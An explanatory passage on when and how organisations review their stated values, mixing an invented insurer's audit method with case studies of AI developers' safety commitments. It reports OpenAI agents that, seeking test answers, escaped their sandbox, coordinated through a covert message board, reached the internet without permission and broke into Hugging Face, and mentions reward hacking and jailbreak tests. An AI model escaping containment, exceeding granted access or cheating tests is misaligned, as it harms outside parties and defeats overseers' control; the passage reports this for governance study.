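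A triggered review can be smaller than a fixed-date review because it covers one change. In the table, it is assumed to cost $8,000 and finish two weeks after the change.

| Marlow's options (invented) | Average wait | Changes unreviewed at a typical moment | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reviews | 26 weeks | 3 | $30,000 |
| Quarterly reviews | 6.5 weeks | 0.75 | $120,000 |
| Monthly reviews | 2.2 weeks | 0.25 | $360,000 |
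| Annual reviews plus triggers, staff declare all six changes | 2 weeks | 0.23 | $78,000 |
| Annual reviews plus triggers, staff declare four of six | 10 weeks | 1.15 | $62,000 |
| Twice-yearly reviews plus triggers, staff declare four of six | 5.7 weeks | 0.65 | $92,000 |

Triggers with an annual review appear to be good value if staff catch every change. If staff miss two, those changes wait 26 weeks on average and raise the overall average to ten weeks. Adding a second fixed review each year brings the average wait below that of quarterly reviews and costs $28,000 less than they do. The advantage in waiting time is small. If staff missed three changes instead of two, the average wait would be 7.5 weeks, slightly longer than with quarterly reviews.

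These averages probably overstate how well triggers work, because the changes that staff fail to declare won't be a random sample. Managers have the most reason to keep quiet about the changes most likely to fail a review.

### Events worth naming, and who may declare them

An event that triggers a review should be one that anyone can recognise, such as Marlow removing a step at which a person approved a payment. "A significant increase in autonomy" is a poor trigger because people can disagree about what is significant. Whoever sees the event first should be able to declare a trigger, even though that person is seldom in charge of the project.

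| Trigger | Marlow's wording (invented) | Who may declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | In tests, an agent gets a payment approved without the documents Marlow requires | The staff who run the tests |
| Incident or near miss | An agent opens a file or attempts a payment that its task did not call for, whether or not anyone is harmed | Any employee, including on-call security staff |
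| More autonomy or access | Agents receive a new login, or a human approval step disappears | The administrator who issues the login or changes the workflow |
| New user group | Marlow begins to cover children, or people who do not read English well | The head of customer service |
| Contract that tests a value | An employer offers 40,000 new customers if Marlow drops human review for them | The lawyer who drafts the contract |

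Marlow can afford to let staff declare triggers freely, since a false alarm costs $8,000. Cancelling a trigger should be harder, because the list offers little protection if the head of claims can dismiss an alarm about the claims system. Someone outside the project should decide whether to cancel and give written reasons for cancelling.

Some changes happen without any decision at Marlow. If its agents run on another company's model, the supplier may replace that model overnight, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives model updates and the end of early trial releases as examples of when a public body might reassess its risks. But its general rule is to reassess "as required", which lets a busy team decide that no reassessment is needed.

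AI developers commonly use both fixed dates and events to trigger reviews. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists set times for evaluations, conditions for halting development and periodic policy updates among the shared features in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months and gives it to its board. At Marlow's rate of change, that interval would typically leave between 0.75 and 1.5 changes awaiting review.

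### Review duties in law and in standards

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to the largest developers of the most capable models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's text closely, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

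The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, and outside auditors certify organisations against it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance, with no certification. Marlow could adopt either the ISO/IEC standard or the NIST framework, but the two state laws and the code's safety chapter apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

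| Source | Fixed interval | Events that prompt a review | What the organisation reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | At least once a year | The developer sets and publishes its own criteria | Its framework for catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | At least once a year | Largely as in California | Its framework for catastrophic risk |
| EU code | At least every 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework, or adherence to it, has been undermined, for example by a serious incident or near miss | Whether its framework for large-scale risks is adequate, and whether it has followed it |
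| ISO/IEC 42001 | Intervals that the organisation plans | Significant changes | Its AI policy, its management system and its risks |
| NIST framework | Intervals that the organisation chooses | None specified | Its risk management process and the results |

None of the five requires a values review. The two state laws and NIST's periodic review concern risk controls, although NIST also asks organisations to document their mission and their goals for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer. Its guidance recommends basing the AI policy partly on the organisation's values, and the organisation must check that the policy is still suitable and effective. The EU code comes closest to examining conduct, because a signatory must list each time it departed from its own framework and explain why. But a signatory could pass that assessment while breaking promises about fairness or privacy that its framework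 doesn't cover.

Developers also choose which document the yearly duty covers. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond the legal minimum, is still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Both companies are therefore legally required to review their compliance frameworks, but only OpenAI's own promise commits it to a yearly review of the more demanding Preparedness Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will formally assess the compliance document at least once a year and reconsider its EU reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

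### The Hugging Face incident as a history of decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, without being told to, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, for which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's August technical report shows what people at OpenAI knew and chose over the preceding two months.

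In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged notes. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

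The agents kept going until July 4, when they crashed the software service that hosted the board. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

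Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the running evaluations. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and told Hugging Face, then disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

Marlow's list would have forced reviews on June 27 and July 5, and one before that in May, because an agent reaching the internet without permission is a near miss even if it does no damage. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong each time, so the failure before July 7 was mainly in how they used the information. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the June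 responders had also identified it. The leaders repaired the service without the facts that would have raised the larger question of whether to keep testing these models in this environment.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test questions, persistent models, and agents that influenced one another. It also accepts that its response was weak. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says more firmly that they "should have" done so.

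OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include this evaluation. Designing a trigger therefore includes deciding which systems to monitor.

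Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own details "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". It also asks whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has not made the answer public. Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. By OpenAI's account, it did not know for nearly all of that time that its models were involved, so the delay reflects poor detection more than concealment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. After the report came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still pointed to matters that the company had not disclosed.

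OpenAI's published account includes the June 27 advice but not the reasons for it. The on-call staff may have weighed safety against the drawbacks of interrupting the test, or they may have thought the activity harmless. A decision record from that day would help to show whether staff considered the organisation's values but put a deadline first, or whether nobody thought to apply them.

OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The 30-minute rule seems the most useful of these changes because it requires a reason to continue after a severe alert, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued in the absence of a reason to stop it.

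### How a tolerated anomaly stops working as a trigger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it "normalisation of deviance" when people come to accept warning signs that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They analysed the damage and decided the seal still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again.

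The shuttle's O-ring seals kept getting damaged, and engineers compared each new case with those they had already accepted. By 1985, they considered normal a burnt ring that would have been shocking in 1981. After a worse case that year, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches over the seals. A manager then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. NASA had a trigger for review and someone responsible for responding to it, but waiving the constraint had become part of preparing for a launch.

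Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision to accept a risk looked reasonable in light of the one before. This contradicts the popular explanation that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, telling staff to take safety more seriously would not have helped much, because they believed they already did.

Parts of OpenAI's incident fit this pattern. Responders on June 27 knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and judged it tolerable. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend, as a common problem in training. People who regularly see models cheat may well treat a stranger form of cheating as the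 same problem.

But the anomalies at OpenAI lasted about two months, compared with more than four years at NASA, and OpenAI describes no formal decision to accept them. The May observation seems to have failed simply because it never reached the people in charge. Vaughan found this at NASA as well and called it structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work between units keeps each from seeing what the others know, without anyone hiding it. The remedy for this is a route from the team that has the information to whoever can act on it, whereas an anomaly that everybody knows about and accepts needs someone who hasn't grown used to it.

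Marlow could guard against normalisation by counting incidents. Suppose its agents open files they do not need twice in January, five times in February and nine times in March, and a security analyst closes each case as harmless. The analyst may be right each time, but if ten such cases in a quarter forced a review, whatever the verdicts, someone who had not closed the earlier ones would still see the rise. Marlow could also count cancelled triggers and send a third cancellation for the same reason to the board. The board should have to approve any increase in the limit on incidents, or the count will soon stop forcing reviews, just as NASA's launch constraint failed to stop launches.

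### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI reacted much faster to a capability threshold a month later. On the night of August 6, it concluded from tests and expert assessments that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out this level. Wording a trigger this way is sensible when testing takes weeks.

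OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. This is an imperfect conflict case because OpenAI had just suffered a public breach, so customers, regulators and its own security staff all gave it reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its stated values.

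OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model, and argued that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests in a set of tests built to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident, placing tempting targets near a very hard task. Sol went after them in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

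Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI had said in the framework that it would make the update before any model reached that level, and for that reason had not specified the safeguards such a model would need. The campaign accepts that OpenAI paused some work and adopted new protections, but describes them as "improvised at the moment of need". It also says the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at the Critical level, which makes the August 28 restart look doubtful. OpenAI answers that it resumed only after putting new security requirements in place, and that its safeguards meet the framework's general standard of sufficiently minimising the risk of severe harm.

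Astra's test results don't settle this dispute. The safeguards may be excellent, but OpenAI chose them after it knew what Astra could do and while it was waiting to release the model. If OpenAI had written the standard a year earlier, an outsider could have checked whether Astra met it. Now the outsider has to trust that OpenAI would have set the same standard if it hadn't had a model waiting for release.

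### The Preparedness Framework's overdue update

A review on a fixed date should have caught the gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, commits the company to reviewing the document, and potentially updating it, "at least once a year". A review was therefore due by April 2026, almost four months before the Astra alarm.

OpenAI promised to review the framework every year, not to update it, so an unchanged document does not prove that it broke its promise. Somebody may have read the framework in April and found nothing to change. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the text predates OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. The text does not mention that the company now consists of two entities, or that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. A careful reader would have noticed both omissions. If OpenAI did hold a review, it could have answered the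 criticism by publishing a dated note of who took part and why they changed nothing.

The staff responsible may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

On August 18, OpenAI said that it "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave an overview of safeguards from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, nearly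 20 months after the last one.

Review dates are easy to miss because missing one usually has no consequences. Marlow could change that by making a permission depend on the review. If the board had not signed a completed review by March 31, the agents would lose their authority to refuse claims above $5,000 the next morning, and human handlers would take over those claims until the board signed. The head of claims would have to find the handlers, and so would have a good reason to start asking about the review in February.

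## Checking past decisions against the values

Once a date or a trigger has started a review, the reviewers can use a decision audit to judge what managers decided. They list the period's decisions, pick out the conflict cases, and have two people judge separately whether each one followed the value. Marlow, the invented insurer, audits a year of decisions about refused claims to check whether they kept its promise of human review.

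### Listing decisions and finding the conflict cases

Reviewers can only find breaches among the decisions on their list. Board minutes and approval logs record launches, contracts and budgets, but they are a poor guide to what Marlow rejected or never acted on. If managers refused to buy the $5 automated review, no launch would prompt an audit, yet that refusal is some of the best evidence Marlow has. The reviewers therefore also read rejected proposals, cancelled projects and unanswered requests.

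Decisions not to act are the hardest to list, because there are so many things an organisation could have done but didn't. Marlow could count one whenever somebody with authority received a written proposal or warning and did not act on it within 60 days. For example, the list would include a claims handler's proposal to translate the review form into Spanish if the head of claims never replied.

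Marlow's list contains 240 decisions. In most of them, such as renewing a contract for document scanners, following the value took no extra money or time. Marlow counts a decision as a conflict case only if following the value would have added some minimum expense or delay, say $5,000 or a week, because almost any decision would qualify without a minimum. Whoever sorts the decisions should see the options and how much money and time each would take, but not which option managers chose. Otherwise the sorter may be tempted to conclude that an embarrassing case involved no real conflict.

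For each conflict case, the reviewers gather the decision record and any emails, quotes and draft budgets from before the decision. Two reviewers who took no part in the decisions then work through the same written guide without seeing each other's answers. They record whether the decision followed the value as worded, whether the risk committee had approved an exception beforehand, and whether the law required the choice anyway. Checking the legal requirement is a rough version of the counterfactual test. If the file contains no reasons, the reviewers can record what managers chose, but not whether the value influenced the choice.

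### A sample of 40 decisions, then all 240

Suppose Marlow starts with a random sample of 40 of the 240 decisions. Twelve are conflict cases, and managers followed the value in nine of them, or 75%.

Twelve cases are too few to say much about the rest. A 95% interval shows how little, and a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for small samples. It keeps every true rate that would not make nine out of twelve a surprising result. If the true rate is p, the share in a sample of twelve has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/12), and Wilson's interval contains each p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 75%. At p = 47%, the standard error is 14.4 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 28 points, which just reaches 75%. At the other end, the limit is 91%. So Marlow's managers might keep the value nine times in ten or slightly less than half the time, and the sample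 cannot tell the board which. (The true interval is a little narrower, because Marlow sampled a sixth of a fixed list and the formula assumes an endless one.)

A more familiar shortcut uses the standard error at 75% and gives a range of about 51% to 99%. It fails badly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If managers had followed the value in all twelve cases, the shortcut would give an interval of 100% to 100%, even though twelve decisions can't prove that managers always follow it. Wilson's method would give 76% to 100%.

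Marlow then sorts all 240 decisions and finds 72 conflict cases. Managers followed the value in 48 of them, or 67%. This figure has no sampling error for that year, but it could be wrong if the list is incomplete or the reviewers misjudged cases. Sorting the other 200 decisions takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Coding the 60 additional conflict cases takes another 240 hours if two reviewers each spend two hours on every case. A company with thousands of decisions could avoid most of the coding time by sorting them all and coding only a random sample of the conflict cases.

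The 168 routine decisions all matched the value, since nothing pulled against it. Adding them to the score gives 216 out of 240, or 90%:

| Marlow's decisions (invented) | Number | Matched the value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 168 | 168 | 100% |
| Conflict cases | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| All | 240 | 216 | 90% |

Marlow could raise its overall score from 90% to 93% next year by listing another 100 routine decisions, even if its managers behaved no better. The score for conflict cases would stay at 67%.

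Even the 67% figure gives small and large sacrifices equal weight. Suppose following the value would have cost less than $10,000 in 50 of the cases, and managers followed it in 40 of those but in only eight of the 22 more expensive ones. Marlow's managers would then be keeping the promise in 80% of the cheaper cases and 36% of the more expensive ones. The board would surely want to know this before the agents make every review more expensive.

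### How far the two reviewers agree

The 48 depends on judgment, so Marlow also has to report how often its reviewers reached the same answer independently.

| Marlow (invented) | Reviewer B: followed | Reviewer B: not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: followed | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| Reviewer A: not followed | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 48 | 24 | 72 |

The two reviewers agreed on 60 of the 72 cases, or 83%, but they would have agreed on some of them by chance. Each reviewer answered "followed" two thirds of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would be expected to both say "followed" in 32 cases and both say "not followed" in eight, agreeing on 40. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. The reviewers agreed on 20 more cases than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is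 20/32 = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On one widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary, so it is more useful to check how much the disagreements could change the score. The score would be 42 out of 72 (58%) if all twelve disputed cases were decided against the managers, and 54 (75%) if all were decided for them. Marlow's reviewers discuss the twelve cases with the files open, and a third person decides any that remain. Six are decided for the managers and six against, which gives a final score of 48 (67%). Marlow keeps the reviewers' original answers for calculating kappa, because after the discussion it would always be 1.

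Reading the disputed cases as a group can show why the reviewers disagree. If eight of the twelve involve claims that Marlow paid in part, the reviewers probably disagree about whether a part-payment counts as a refusal, and the problem is more with the wording than with their judgment.

### Exceptions and breaches

That leaves 24 decisions that did not follow the value. Suppose the board's risk committee had approved nine of them in writing beforehand, within its 30-day limit. The other 15 are breaches. Marlow should publish all three numbers: 48 decisions that followed the value, nine exceptions and 15 breaches.

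If the organisation counted approved exceptions as compliance, its score would rise to 57 out of 72, or 79%, and the committee could raise it further by approving more exceptions. If it counted them as breaches, managers would gain nothing by asking permission and would stop asking. Exceptions and breaches also call for different responses. Fifteen breaches mean managers are ignoring the value or don't know it applies to them, while nine exceptions for the same reason may mean the board should reword the value.

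The 48 decisions that were consistent with the value can't all be attributed to it. If the law already required 14 of them, the value guided at most 34.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Outsiders can attempt a similar audit from public documents. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Each of the 16 companies scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The scores cover conduct up to December 31, 2024.

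The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, each giving a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 (76%). If each awarded points at about the final rate of 53%, they would agree on half the pairs by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.51, which is lower than Marlow's. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "protecting children".

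Some of the scores are inflated in the same way as Marlow's routine decisions. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking audio and images as AI-made, but only eight of the 16 developed models that produce either. The other eight passed because they had nothing to mark. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, a commitment with less obvious commercial appeal.

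The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other actions worked against that step. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. A reviewer at Marlow who applied that rule would mark human review as kept because a review team existed, whatever its budget.

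Publishing every score lets readers trace mistakes that they couldn't trace from the averages alone. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, while its results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with no points, while the table of scores gives it all three.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed the highest-scoring companies least.

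### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public material on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They also surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Each expert gave a letter grade for each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

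Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the index, what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say publicly differs from how those companies do business and lobby, which makes their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

That conclusion is directly relevant to a values review, but the grades are not, because the experts judged the companies against absolute standards of safety rather than against their own promises. Mistral, for example, has published no full safety framework, so it can fail the index without having one to break. A company could also keep every promise it made and still get a D because it promised too little.

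The institute's own views also affect what earns credit. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer that openly opposes such a prohibition loses marks for disagreeing, though it may be acting consistently with its published values. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group that has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far the panel agreed or whether the experts with the strongest public positions graded differently from the rest.

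None of this makes the evidence wrong, and the institute publishes it in long appendices. A reviewer who distrusts the grades can ignore them and code the evidence against each company's own statements.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, holds AI companies to their own words. Its public site, Watchtower, tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and suspected violations of them. Gallagher summarises the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

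In the clearest example, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later said that it had carried out more.

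These are conflict cases, but the Midas Project found them by looking for failures. A company that made fifty hard decisions well and one badly would appear on its site only for the bad one. Its cases can show that a breach probably happened, but not how often breaches happen.

Its dispute with OpenAI is harder to code. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the framework's table of requirements for such models, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developers' intentions, as a safeguard "for large-scale internal deployment". In the same table, OpenAI describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

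The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards. OpenAI had already said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording "doesn't look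 ambiguous to me".

The wording alone favours the critics, because the safeguards column sets no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI's reading is plausible, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

The evidence about the model is mixed. The security company Irregular found in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and struggled with long-term planning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If it had taken the same approach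 to autonomy, it might well have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

Under Marlow's method, one reviewer could code this release as a breach and another as a decision the value did not cover. Knowing when the narrower reading of the value first appeared would help to settle the disagreement. If somebody at OpenAI wrote that reading down before the model's test results arrived, the company had probably found an error in the value's wording. If the reading first appeared afterwards, managers in effect gave themselves an exception that no one had approved as one.

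The question returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) notes that they reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. In September, the Midas Project also said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

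### What outsiders cannot see

Companies write most of the public evidence, so it is incomplete in predictable ways. Unlike a launch, an abandoned launch usually leaves no trace, so no outside auditor would count a profitable product that a developer quietly shelved because it conflicted with a stated value. Companies' silence also hides breaches. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish a company that did nothing to prevent insider theft from one that kept a good programme secret, which a company may have sound security reasons to do.

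Outside scores therefore partly measure how much companies publish. Companies also rarely publish the options their managers rejected and what they expected each to cost, which is the information an auditor needs most.

Courts can sometimes obtain such records. On November 15, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation concerns what OpenAI knew when it made those decisions, so emails and minutes from the time would be central to proving or rebutting it.

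A scorer's opinions matter less when the scorer takes the criteria from the company's own text and sets them before looking at the evidence. Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the commitments but refined the criteria as they scored. That is understandable when promises are vague, but it leaves room for judgment. Choosing two reviewers who disagree about the value itself also helps. If an advocate for patients and a finance manager both code a decision at Marlow as a breach, neither reviewer's sympathies can explain the result.

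### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) is unusual because litigation has put much of the evidence on the record. The facts in the table come mainly from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Item | Entry for this case |
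|---|---|
| Stated value | Customers may not use Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| Where it appears | Contract terms, which Anthropic kept when it loosened others for national security work |
| Pressure | In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept it |
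| Decision | Anthropic refused on February 26 |
| What followed | On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. On March 6, the department ordered its removal within 180 days |
| Exception | None known |

Anthropic plainly followed the value. It had written the limits down before the demand arrived, and it refused a specific offer on a known date. The link between the refusal and its consequences is also unusually clear. In an April order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced, three appeals judges wrote that the refusal was the "impetus" for the designation, and that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic as a result.

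The size of the cost is less certain. The government at first banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers later described one of the designations more narrowly, saying contractors could still use Claude for other work. The audit needs to know the loss Anthropic expected on February 26, which the public record does not show. Anthropic may have thought the Pentagon would back down.

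It is harder to establish whether the value guided the decision. The law does not explain the refusal, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Commercial interest might explain it, since Anthropic sells itself as a careful developer and, by giving way, could have lost customers and staff worth more than the contracts. Anthropic may also have doubted that Claude was reliable enough to control weapons, and a company with no moral objection to such weapons could still refuse to be responsible for their mistakes. Or it may have wanted to stop a large customer from rewriting its terms. All of these motives could have influenced the decision alongside the value. Minutes or messages from February 24 to 26, with estimates of what each choice would cost, would help to show which ones did.

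A reviewer could reasonably code the decision as "followed, at a cost", with moderate confidence that the value guided the choice. A second reviewer could also reasonably answer "cannot tell" when asked whether the value guided it.

The government, citing national security, rejected any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, and President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and a supplier that can withhold it has a veto over them. Since the Pentagon says it does not want these uses, the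 dispute seems to have been mostly about who decides. The limits may therefore have prevented little, though the refusal was no less damaging to Anthropic.

Two courts have reached opposite results on two designations made under different statutes. In late August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

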